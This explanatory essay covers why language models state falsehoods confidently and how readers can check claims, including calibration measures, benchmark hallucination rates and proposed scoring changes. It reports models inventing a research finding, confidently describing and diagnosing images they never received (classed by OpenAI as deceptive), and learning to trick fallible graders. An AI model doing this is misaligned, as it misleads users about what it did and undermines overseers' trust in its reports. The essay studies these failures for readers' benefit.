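# Confident errors in fluent AI answers, and how to check the claims that matter

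## What it means for a capable source to be unreliable

Large language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary prose. They often answer even hard questions correctly, but some of their answers are false, and a false answer can read exactly like a true one. The researcher Sam Illingworth encountered a clear case in April 2026, when he asked Anthropic's Claude to summarise a research paper. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%.

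Illingworth recounts in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (2026) that he and Kirsten Jack published the paper in 2018, after running poetry workshops with two community groups, one in Manchester for people living with mental health needs and one in Bristol for asylum seekers and refugees. The participants wrote poems about environmental change, and Illingworth and Jack studied the poems to learn what people knew and thought about it. They did not measure memory. The figure of 27% appears nowhere in the paper, and the summary also had the year wrong. Illingworth says the summary was well written and had the tone of an abstract, and that a figure like 27% "makes a sentence feel checked". He says he caught the error only because the work was his own.

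That was one of the best models of its time, and Illingworth finds that models have improved a good deal since. In his own use, he now almost never sees invented references. Instead he sees overclaims, where the source is real but the summary overstates what it shows, for instance by turning a correlation into a cause. These may be harder to catch, since a reader who looks up the source will find that it exists.

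### Four properties that are easy to confuse

A source's capability is the difficulty of the questions and tasks it can get right. The leading models are very capable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had reached gold-medal scores on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. Those problems are far harder than summarising a paper about poetry workshops. Reliability is how consistently a source is right on a given kind of question, and capability does not guarantee it. A source can also be reliable without being very capable, like a pocket calculator, which can do very little but almost never makes a mistake.

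One way to see the gap between capability and reliability is to give a model the same task several times. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant problems, many of which needed web browsing and several steps of reasoning, and 26 simulated customer-service requests. Each model tried each task five times under the same conditions. If a model succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency score for that task is (2p − 1)². Five successes out of five give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04.

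All the scores were low, so a model that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. Smaller models were frequently as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Many models also did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions, although most coped well with deliberate technical faults. A model that fails all five times also gets a 1, so the score measures only one part of reliability, and two benchmarks are limited evidence. Still, two years of large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains on the researchers' overall measure of reliability, which is evidence against the idea that reliability automatically improves with capability.

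Fluency is how smooth, well organised and easy to read an answer is, whether or not it is true. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example in which a wrong answer was tidier than a right one. The example is a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. One model answered "sugar cube" and defended this in three numbered points. The riddle calls for something dark and sugar is white, but the model said that a cube looks dark once it is in the coffee. A second model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, considered a pencil and a candle, gave confused reasons why they might fit, and then settled on the coffee bean.

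Expressed confidence is how sure an answer sounds, including any confidence it states, as distinct from any uncertainty inside the model. It can be low when the answer is right ("I'm not certain, but I think the capital of Australia is Canberra") and high when the answer is wrong, as Illingworth found. A false claim is a confident error if it shows no sign of doubt, and a hedged error if it comes with a specific signal that it might be wrong. A standing notice that AI can make mistakes does not count as such a signal, because it appears with true answers too.

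Researchers and journalists usually call a plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, stresses that such falsehoods can arise without anyone intending to deceive. Shao's opening example is a Google search summary that presented as fact an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers. That falsehood came from a page the system had found, whereas Illingworth's 27% had no identifiable source. The term covers both kinds of error, whether they are stated confidently or hedged.

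### Calibration and discrimination

A source's stated confidence is useful to a reader only if it is related to accuracy. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy across a whole set of answers. If a source is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence should be true. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model that gives every answer 70% confidence and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated. A reader still can't tell from those confidence levels which answers are wrong.

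Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. The standard measure is AUROC. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), a dataset of answers and stated confidence from 33 models, defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen error. AUROC is 1 when every correct answer received higher confidence than every error, and 0.5 when confidence carries no information about correctness.

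Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Model A gives every answer 70% confidence. Model B gives 90% confidence to 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 40% to the other 40, of which 16 are right. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but A's AUROC is 0.5 and B's is about 0.79 (counting ties as half). A reader with time to check 40 answers from each model would find about 12 of A's 30 errors by picking at random, but 24 of B's 30 by checking the answers B marked as doubtful.

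Now suppose B assigns 99% and 80% confidence to the same two groups. The order of the answers has not changed, so the AUROC stays at 0.79. Calibration is now poor, because the answers at 80% are right only 40% of the time. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy with each group weighted by its size, rises from 0 to about 0.21.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense think AUROC is the less useful measure in deployment because it doesn't show whether confidence scores match how often the answers are correct. That seems right for someone deciding whether to act on a single claim without checking it, but wrong for someone with twenty claims and time to check five, who mostly needs to know which to check first.

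Models' stated confidence has often done badly on both discrimination and calibration. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compared the confidence that models stated with the probabilities they computed internally. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60, barely better than chance, while the internal probabilities had one of 0.63 to 0.75. Stated confidence also had a larger calibration error, at 0.16 to 0.27 against 0.03 to 0.11. The calibration comparison favors the internal probabilities because the researchers had first rescaled them to match observed accuracy, but such rescaling cannot change an AUROC. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in newer models, especially Claude models, but discrimination on the general assistant tasks had not, and had even got worse in some of the latest releases.

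A source can also abstain, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Overreliance means accepting wrong answers from a source, and underreliance means rejecting right ones. A lecturer who repeated the 27% to a class would have relied on Claude too much. Someone who rejected the coffee bean answer because of the muddle before it would have relied on that model too little. Expressed confidence can cause either mistake. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that people tend to act on a wrong answer that sounds sure and to double-check a right one that sounds hesitant.

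An independent check would have helped the lecturer, meaning a test of a claim that would not fail for the same reason the original answer failed. Illingworth's memory of his own study was an independent check, but asking Claude whether it was sure might not have been.

### How a chat model is made

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, from an enormous body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the second stage, describes a base model that responds to a quiz question with another quiz question, because such questions usually come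 in lists in its training text.

The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into something that answers. Developers first train it on examples of good responses; InstructGPT, an early chat model, needed roughly 13,000 of them, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer receives a score, and the training adjusts the model towards answers that score well. The score may come from a reward model, a separate network that learns to predict how people rank several responses to the same prompt. It may also come from a program that grades the answer, for instance by checking whether a mathematical result matches or whether code passes its tests. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes the usual score as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, though the leading companies do not document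 what they use for their reasoning models.

Pretraining does not tie tone to truth, because people write false things confidently and a network that learns to predict their sentences also learns their tone. According to *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a model learns "how people express confidence, not how often they are right". Research abstracts have an assured tone and often include a percentage, so a model writing in that style will tend to produce both, whatever the study found. Something like this may have happened to Illingworth's paper, though nobody has traced that error.

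*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested base models that had to answer directly, without reasoning first, and found that nearly all of them, including quite small ones, gave well-calibrated probabilities to different answers. So pretraining does leave some information about likely errors inside the network, but the wording of an answer may not reflect it.

Training a model on answers graded by a program does not correct overconfident wording, because the program checks only the result. "The answer is 12" and "I think it's 12, but I'm unsure about the second step" both score 1 if the answer is 12 and 0 if it isn't. Dan Klein, a professor at UC Berkeley, told Axios that these systems are "plausibility engines", not truth engines (*AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*). That description is too harsh for this kind of training, which does reward correct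 answers, at least on questions a program can grade.

Training on preferences tends to discourage models from expressing uncertainty, even when it is warranted. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five publicly available reward models pairs of answers, some of which opened with an admission of uncertainty. All five preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average. The reward models may have learned this from people. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that human raters didn't particularly favor emphatic certainty, but marked down expressions of doubt.

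A developer can still make calibration a goal in its own right. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model to behave, asks Claude to avoid conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it has. Outsiders have little published evidence of how closely any company meets such aims. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public technical reports for nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of test results in each but no calibration figure in any.

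People have long dealt with capable but unreliable human sources. Someone with a rare illness goes to the most brilliant specialist they can find, knowing that the specialist is sometimes wrong and may sound no different when that happens. They accept much of the advice without checking it, but get a second opinion before agreeing to surgery. A reasonable starting point with capable language models is to do the same, consulting them freely and confirming what matters before acting on it. This assumes that a model's mistakes are enough like a specialist's for the same habit to work.

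## Why capable models state falsehoods with confidence, and how often

How closely a model's mistakes resemble a specialist's depends partly on what causes them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain the causes mathematically, starting with a small experiment. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. They also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's PhD dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". The real title is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning".

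Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that pretraining creates such errors and that the usual way of grading models preserves them. They prove the pretraining claim as a theorem but support the grading claim mostly with an argument about incentives, which is easier to dispute.

### How pretraining produces errors

The theorem relies on the fact that a model can reliably write true statements only if it gives them more probability than false ones, which in effect means it can tell the two apart. On topics where this is hard to do, a model will also write false statements.

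To make this exact, Kalai and colleagues divide all the plausible statements on a topic into valid ones and errors. They assume that the training text contains no errors at all, which is generous to the model. Then they set up an imaginary test called "Is it valid?". Half of its items come from the training text's distribution and half are errors picked at random. The base model serves as the judge. If there are E possible errors, it accepts a statement when its own probability of writing that statement is above 1/E, and otherwise rejects it. The result is:

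error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − (number of valid statements ÷ E) − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's own writing that is false, and the misclassification rate is the share of test items it misjudges. The middle term is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is the gap between the share of the model's writing and the share of the training text that lie above the 1/E cut-off. Pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions by scaling the probabilities above the cut-off up or down. When both terms are near zero, a model that misjudges 10% of the test items will be wrong in at least about 20% of what it writes.

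The factor of 2 appears because valid statements and errors each make up half of the test. If the model accepts an error, it would write that error with a probability above 1/E, which is more than twice the error's 1/(2E) share of the test. If the model rejects valid statements that make up 10% of the training text, those statements make up 5% of the test. When δ is small, about 10% of the model's own writing must also fall below the cut-off. Nearly all of that writing is false, because each valid statement below the cut-off has a probability of at most 1/E, so valid statements can account for very little of it.

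Birthdays are among the hardest facts for a model to get right, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and nothing about a name predicts the date. A model that never saw someone's birthday in training can do no better than chance at judging it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language post about the research, compares this to sorting photos of pets. With millions of labelled photos, an algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs, but it could never learn to tell a pet's birthday. By contrast, large models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns.

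Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts a model has never seen, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species recorded only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. In the same way, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of the birthdays that come up later will be ones the model never saw. A base model that imitates the training text will supply dates for those too, and nearly all of them will be wrong, so it should be wrong on at least about 20% of birthdays.

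The proof holds even if the model memorises every fact it has seen, including those it saw only once. It uses the facts seen once only to estimate how many facts the model has missed. The 20% is approximate because the full theorem subtracts a correction that depends on the number of training examples. By my arithmetic, the correction lowers the floor to under 8% with a million examples, but only to about 19% with a billion.

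The theorem covers arbitrary facts, but models also make other kinds of mistakes. In ten attempts at counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3". The correct answer is one, and finding it requires no rare fact. Letters are hard for the model to count because it receives text as tokens such as "EEP". DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 got the answer by spelling the word out first. Real training text also contains many falsehoods that models can repeat, so actual error rates may be higher than the floor.

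Errors should be most common on facts that rarely appear in a model's training data. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears there so often. They are much more likely to get an obscure date or the title of a little-read dissertation wrong, even if they can do very hard mathematics.

### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

Developers could in principle use post-training to teach the model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues think that grading discourages this. Under the usual score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, an answer with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. A random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Across thousands of questions, a model that always guesses will score higher than an otherwise identical one that abstains when it is unsure.

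Kalai and colleagues then looked at how ten influential benchmarks treat abstention. They took most of them from two popular leaderboards.

| Benchmark | How it scores an answer | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Multiple choice | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple choice | None |
| IFEval | A program checks whether the answer follows instructions | None |
| Omni-MATH | Match with a reference answer | None |
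| WildBench | A language model grades it from 1 to 10 | Partial |
| BBH | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| MATH (level 5) | Match with a reference answer | None |
| MuSR | Multiple choice | None |
| SWE-bench | The code passes its tests | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Multiple choice or match with a reference answer | None |

Even WildBench may reward bluffing. Under its scoring instructions, an answer that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

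OpenAI tested two of its small models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would put o4-mini slightly ahead, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

I find the logic hard to fault, but it is less clear how much of the problem it explains. Benchmarks measure finished models rather than train them, and OpenAI concedes that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. The claim is that developers build models to do well on benchmarks. The effect would be more direct if companies also used the same right-or-wrong score as the reward in reinforcement learning, which outsiders can't confirm for the leading models. And gpt-5-thinking-mini shows that a developer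 can cut errors sharply before the leaderboards change. Kalai and colleagues would still change how leaderboards score answers, deducting points for wrong ones according to a confidence threshold stated in the question.

People who rate answers can also encourage models to sound confident. They tend to mark down expressions of doubt, as the research on reward models and raters found, and they may also like fluent text for its own sake. OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety document published with the model, that models may learn to be overconfident or to trick "fallible graders" even when their internal reasoning shows uncertainty, because success earns a high reward. Kalai and colleagues point out that language models used as graders also sometimes accept long, incorrect answers, even in mathematics.

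### Why search does not remove the incentive, and whether errors are inevitable

Letting a model search the web greatly reduces these errors. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports hallucination rates below 1% for GPT-5.2 with browsing on, in five areas that include law, finance and current news. The grader was a language model with web access. Long answers could still contain errors. If the rate is 1% per factual claim, an answer with 50 independent claims has about a 40% chance of containing at least one error.

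But search doesn't change the scoring. When a model finds nothing useful, a guess still has a better expected score than "I don't know". Search also does little to prevent mistakes like the miscounted Ds, and a model can find a false page, as Google's search summary did with the April Fool's joke about bees.

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are not inevitable, though many writers have concluded that they are. Their counterexample is a program with a calculator and a database of answers to a fixed list of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold. It outputs "I don't know" to everything else, so it never states a falsehood. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the program's output is very different from the training text and its δ is therefore large. The floor on errors applies to a model that keeps imitating its training text, and post-training can move a model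 away from that.

Such a program would be nearly useless as a chatbot, though. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, in broad classes of cases, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A developer can therefore eliminate errors, but must accept many unnecessary refusals unless the model can identify exactly which of its answers are wrong.

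Recognizing whether it knows enough to answer is a separate ability from knowing more answers. OpenAI points out that a small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to work out whether it knows enough to answer.

### What happens inside the model

In 2025 a team at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, tended by default to decline to answer. A group of internal features that the team labelled "can't answer" was active unless the model recognised the subject. A famous name switched those features off, so the model answered. When the researchers artificially activated the recognition features for an invented name, the model made up a fact about the person. This suggests that some confident errors may occur when a name is familiar enough to switch off the refusal but the model has learned almost nothing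 else about the person.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested ten smaller open models from five families on 1,000 questions from each of three sets. The sets mixed answerable questions with ones that had no definite answer or lacked the text needed to answer them. For each question, just before the model produced its first token, they took its score for the most likely token that would begin an answer and subtracted its score for the most likely token that would begin something like "I don't know". If this margin is positive, the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched whether the model went on to answer or abstain about 98% of the time.

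The margin helped distinguish unanswerable questions from answerable ones, with an average AUROC of 0.81, where chance is 0.5. But it still led to an answer on an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% to 41% across the models.

To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each component of the network and trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. They then applied pressure to open or close every gate, and kept the components whose gates resisted. In the median model, only about 5% of components mattered. Those that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers and build up a lead, which the components that promote abstention, acting later, are often too weak to reverse.

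When the researchers multiplied the output of the components that promote abstention, even by 1,000, the number of unsupported answers barely changed. A small separate program that read the activity of the whole circuit and decided whether to answer did help. Its decisions were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the model's own leaning toward answering or abstaining, with far fewer needless refusals.

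So at least some confident errors happen even though the network contains usable signs that it should abstain. The order of the steps is less settled. In Anthropic's account, refusal comes first and recognition cancels it, whereas Nguyen and colleagues found that the tendency to answer builds up first. The teams studied different models and kinds of question, so both could be right. Nguyen and colleagues extended their method to models with up to 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and I would be cautious about assuming that the leading commercial models work the same way.

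### How often models guess wrongly

*AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, contains factual questions in areas such as business, law, health and software engineering. The company sorts responses into correct, incorrect, partial and not attempted, so abstentions are counted separately from errors. The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, answers 10 wrongly and declines 30, its hallucination rate is 10/40, or 25%.

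An h of 50% means that the model gave wrong answers to half of the questions it did not get right, not that half of all its answers are wrong. A model that always answers and is right 95% of the time has an h of 100%, although only 5% of its answers are wrong.

To get the share of given answers that are wrong, one also needs the accuracy, a, which is the share of all questions the model gets right. The wrong answers are then h(1 − a) of all responses. Ignoring partial answers, the share of given answers that are wrong is

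h(1 − a) ÷ (a + h(1 − a))

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis put h at 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, and at 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. Their net scores were 48 and 54. The net score is in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a − h(1 − a) equals 0.48 for Opus 5.5 and 0.54 for Carbon, which gives accuracies (a) of about 65% and 59%. Artificial Analysis lists a similar accuracy, 66%, for Opus 5.5 at a different effort setting.

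| Per 100 questions (approximate) | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 65 | 17 | 17 | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 59 | 5 | 37 | 7% |

Out of every 100 questions, Opus 5.5 got about 7 more right than Carbon, but also about 13 more wrong. People who check every answer anyway might prefer Opus 5.5 here, but those who act on answers without checking them would probably do better with Carbon, even though it recalls less. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had an h of only 4%.

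OpenAI's models have tended to guess more, although one release brought a big improvement. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (September 2026) reported an h of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Accuracy also rose by 4 percentage points, so Astra did not improve merely by refusing questions that Sol would have got right.

In November the company reported a higher h, 59%, for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis had changed the test in between, removing questions that had become too easy. Removing questions a model gets right lowers its accuracy but does not change h, so the new test alone may not explain the rise. I still would not read much into an 8-point difference between two versions of a test.

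These rates do not measure how often everyday answers are wrong. The questions are hard, and the October change made the set harder. They test what a model can recall, whereas many people ask for help with a document they have supplied or a topic the model can look up. Also, h does not separate confident errors from hedged ones.

### Two very different figures for one model

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a much lower figure than 51%. It lists 4.2% for Astra on an "internal hallucination benchmark", against 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini's (2026) Fortune report, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, uses archived copies of the page to show that both figures changed temporarily. The first copies, from the afternoon of 3 September, list 4.2% for Astra. By 5:20 p.m., Astra's figure had dropped to 2% and Sol's from 12.2% to 9.4%. By the next evening, both had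 returned to their original values.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model and the test run, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimate. If this benchmark has that much noise, the difference between 2% and 4.2% may mean very little. Outsiders can't easily tell how noisy it is. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the model's system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items.

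The benchmark may measure false claims that models make about their own capabilities, rather than factual errors. OpenAI lists it under alignment, and elsewhere in the post says that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misstate its own capabilities. The ratio of 12.2 to 4.2 is also close to three, so my guess is that both refer to the same test. If so, the 4.2% covers claims like "I can send that email for you" and doesn't measure errors about birthdays or research findings.

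OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a separate test of factual accuracy, based on real conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol and was less likely to repeat the flagged ones. But OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to produce hallucinations, and it warns that error rates on them are much higher than in ordinary use, so this test can't provide an everyday error rate either.

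### Answers about images and files that never arrived

Sometimes a model gives a confident answer about something it has not received. For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. It classed 87% of responses from its earlier reasoning model o3 as deceptive, compared with 9% from gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI uses "deceptive" for responses that misrepresent what a model did or how it reasoned. In a test with a broken browsing tool, the rate was 61% for o3 and 11% for gpt-5-thinking.

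OpenAI had trained the newer model on tasks of this kind, removing something essential and rewarding the model for admitting that it couldn't finish. That training evidently worked on similar tasks, but it seems to have carried over less well to other unanswerable questions. On AbstentionBench, a wider collection of such questions, OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking abstained in only 53% of the cases where it should have, compared with 44% for o3.

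The improvement with missing images did not last, either. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking was more likely than earlier models to invent an answer when an image was missing. This was partly because some prompts gave strict instructions such as "Only output an integer", which did not allow it to say that the image was missing.

Other companies' models had this problem too. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about images they had not been given, across 20 categories. On average, the models described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions of a kind common in benchmark tests, most did so 90% to 100% of the time.

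Asadi and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose medical images that did not exist, such as chest X-rays and photos of skin. It sometimes reported a missing image or a normal result, but it more often diagnosed a disease, and the diagnoses included heart attacks and melanoma. A patient whose photo failed to upload could therefore be told they have cancer, with nothing in the answer to show that the model had received no photo.

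The grading argument may help explain this. When Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six standard benchmarks, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their scores on average. A question's wording often contains enough clues to make a guess worthwhile. In an extreme case, the researchers trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average without access to any X-rays.

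There is less evidence on the newest models, but some of it is encouraging. When OpenAI gave models a task that needed web search and made the search tool unavailable, GPT-5.6 Sol omitted any mention of the problem about ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra did. That result doesn't establish how Astra handles a missing image.

Training aimed directly at the problem can help. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a method that eliminated invented answers about blank images. The trained model still invented some answers when it received the wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's scan, and it also declined some questions about valid images.

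## How a confident error differs from a hedged one

A hedged error is just as wrong as a confident one, but a hedge can help the reader decide what to do next if it is specific enough. For example, a patient's photo might fail to upload, and a model might diagnose melanoma anyway. The patient has no reason to send the photo again if the diagnosis sounds confident, but would know to check the upload if the model added that it couldn't make out the image.

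If Claude's summary of Illingworth's paper had come with a note that the 27% figure might be wrong, a reader could have looked for the number in the results and found that it wasn't there. A general note that AI summaries can contain mistakes would have left the reader with the entire summary to check.

### Two advisers who are wrong equally often

Imagine two advisers, Ann and Ben, who each make 100 claims and get 20 wrong. Ann sounds sure of every claim. Ben sounds sure of 70 and flags the other 30 as doubtful, and those 30 include 16 of his 20 errors.

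A listener with time to check 30 claims will catch far more errors with Ben. If they check the claims he flagged, they will find 16 errors and miss 4. Ann doesn't indicate which claims to check, so the listener has to pick 30 at random, and will find about 6 errors and miss about 14. To miss only 4 of Ann's errors, they would have to check about 80 of her claims.

Ben's flags also help a reader who can't check anything. The reader can ignore the 30 doubtful claims and act on the other 70, of which about 6% are false. About 20% of the claims they act on from Ann will be false, whichever ones they choose. Ignoring Ben's doubtful claims also means ignoring 14 true ones, so the reader could instead act on doubtful claims only in ways that are easy to undo.

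### Scoring stated confidence

The Brier score measures the difference between Ann and Ben. If a source gives a claim a probability p of being true, the score for that claim is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if false. The Brier score is the average of these scores over all claims. A lower score is better, and 0 is perfect.

A source can't improve its expected score by exaggerating its confidence. If a claim has probability q of being true and the source states confidence p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where lower is better. The second term doesn't depend on p, so the source does best by making p equal to q. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

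If Ann is 100% confident in everything, her 80 true claims score 0 and her 20 false ones score 1, so her Brier score is 0.20. Suppose Ben states 94% confidence in the claims he didn't flag and 47% in the ones he flagged, about how often each group is right.

| Ben's claims | Stated confidence | Score per claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 true, not flagged | 94% | 0.06² = 0.0036 | 0.24 |
| 4 false, not flagged | 94% | 0.94² = 0.8836 | 3.53 |
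| 14 true, flagged | 47% | 0.53² = 0.2809 | 3.93 |
| 16 false, flagged | 47% | 0.47² = 0.2209 | 3.53 |

The total is 11.24, so his Brier score is about 0.11.

The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. If Ann gave every claim 80% confidence, she would be perfectly calibrated and her score would fall from 0.20 to 0.16. Slightly less than half of Ben's advantage therefore comes from calibration, and the rest from knowing which of his claims are shaky.

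### When a guess is worth making

An adviser can also leave out a doubtful claim. Whether that is wise depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Kalai and colleagues propose accounting for this in tests by stating a confidence target, t, in each question. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points.

If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

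p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile only if the expected score is above 0. Multiplying that score by (1 − t), which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. So the model should answer when p is greater than t and abstain when p is less than t.

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a confidence target of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but their formula gives 3.) At a target of 0.75, a model that is 80% likely to be right gains an average of 0.2 points by answering, and one that is 70% likely to be right loses an average of 0.2.

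Suppose Ann and Ben take such a test, and Ben answers "I don't know" instead of making his 30 doubtful claims.

| Confidence target | Penalty per error | Ann's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the usual grading) | 0 | 80 | 66 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 62 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 20 | 54 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −100 | 30 |

Ann scores well ahead under the usual grading, which rewards guessing. With a 1-point penalty for each wrong answer, they are nearly tied, and with a 9-point penalty she scores lower than someone who answers nothing.

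Some human exams have penalized wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want the confidence target stated in the question because a hidden penalty favors whichever model happens to have the right level of caution. With an explicit target, one model can be best at every level by answering more readily at 0.5 than at 0.9. They concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm of a mistake, which varies too much between questions and users for a general test.

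However, a model may not follow a stated target. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, gave Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, 2,000 trivia questions with targets of 0.65 and 0.85. It answered 79% of them on average, and 43% of its answers were wrong.

### How hedging fails

An adviser who added "I could be wrong" to all 100 claims would be honest but no more useful than Ann, because the listener would still have about 14 errors left after 30 checks. A source that almost never hedges has much the same problem. In *Performance of the Large Language Models*, a test of four systems on 237 questions from China's nurse licensing exam, GPT-4o expressed high confidence in all but 5 of its answers. Four of those 5 were wrong, but so were 67 of the high-confidence answers. Someone who checked only those 5 would have found 4 of the 71 errors.

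Vague words are also a problem because a reader can't tell whether "this may be the case" means a 10% chance of error or a 60% chance. Such words can also weaken a claim until there is little left to check. "Poetry may influence memory" would be hard to prove false, and a reader could still believe that Illingworth had found something like that.

An answer that leaves out detail can still be useful if what remains is specific enough. When Kalai and colleagues asked a model for a birthday, "sometime in autumn" would have been true and informative, whereas the exact dates it gave were false. Stating a probability doesn't always help. Kalai and colleagues point out that nobody wants a chatbot to say it is 1/365 certain of a date.

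Hedging the wrong claims can be worse than not hedging at all. If Ben's 30 flags had covered only 2 of his errors, checking them would have left 18 errors, whereas checking 30 claims at random would have left about 14. An adviser could cause this problem by hedging every medical statement, however well established, but never hedging a citation.

A source can also hedge or abstain too much. If Ben flagged 90 claims, he would probably catch nearly all his errors, but his listener would have 90 claims to check. In an extreme example, Terven and colleagues added a filter to Qwen3-14B that estimated the chance that each answer was right and released the answer only if the estimate was above a target. At a target of 0.85, the filter released 2 answers to the 2,000 trivia questions. Both were right, so its error rate was zero, but it was almost useless. A better filter with the same answers and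 target released about 21% of them, and about 89% of those were right, so the first filter had withheld hundreds of correct answers.

### Whether models' stated confidence is informative

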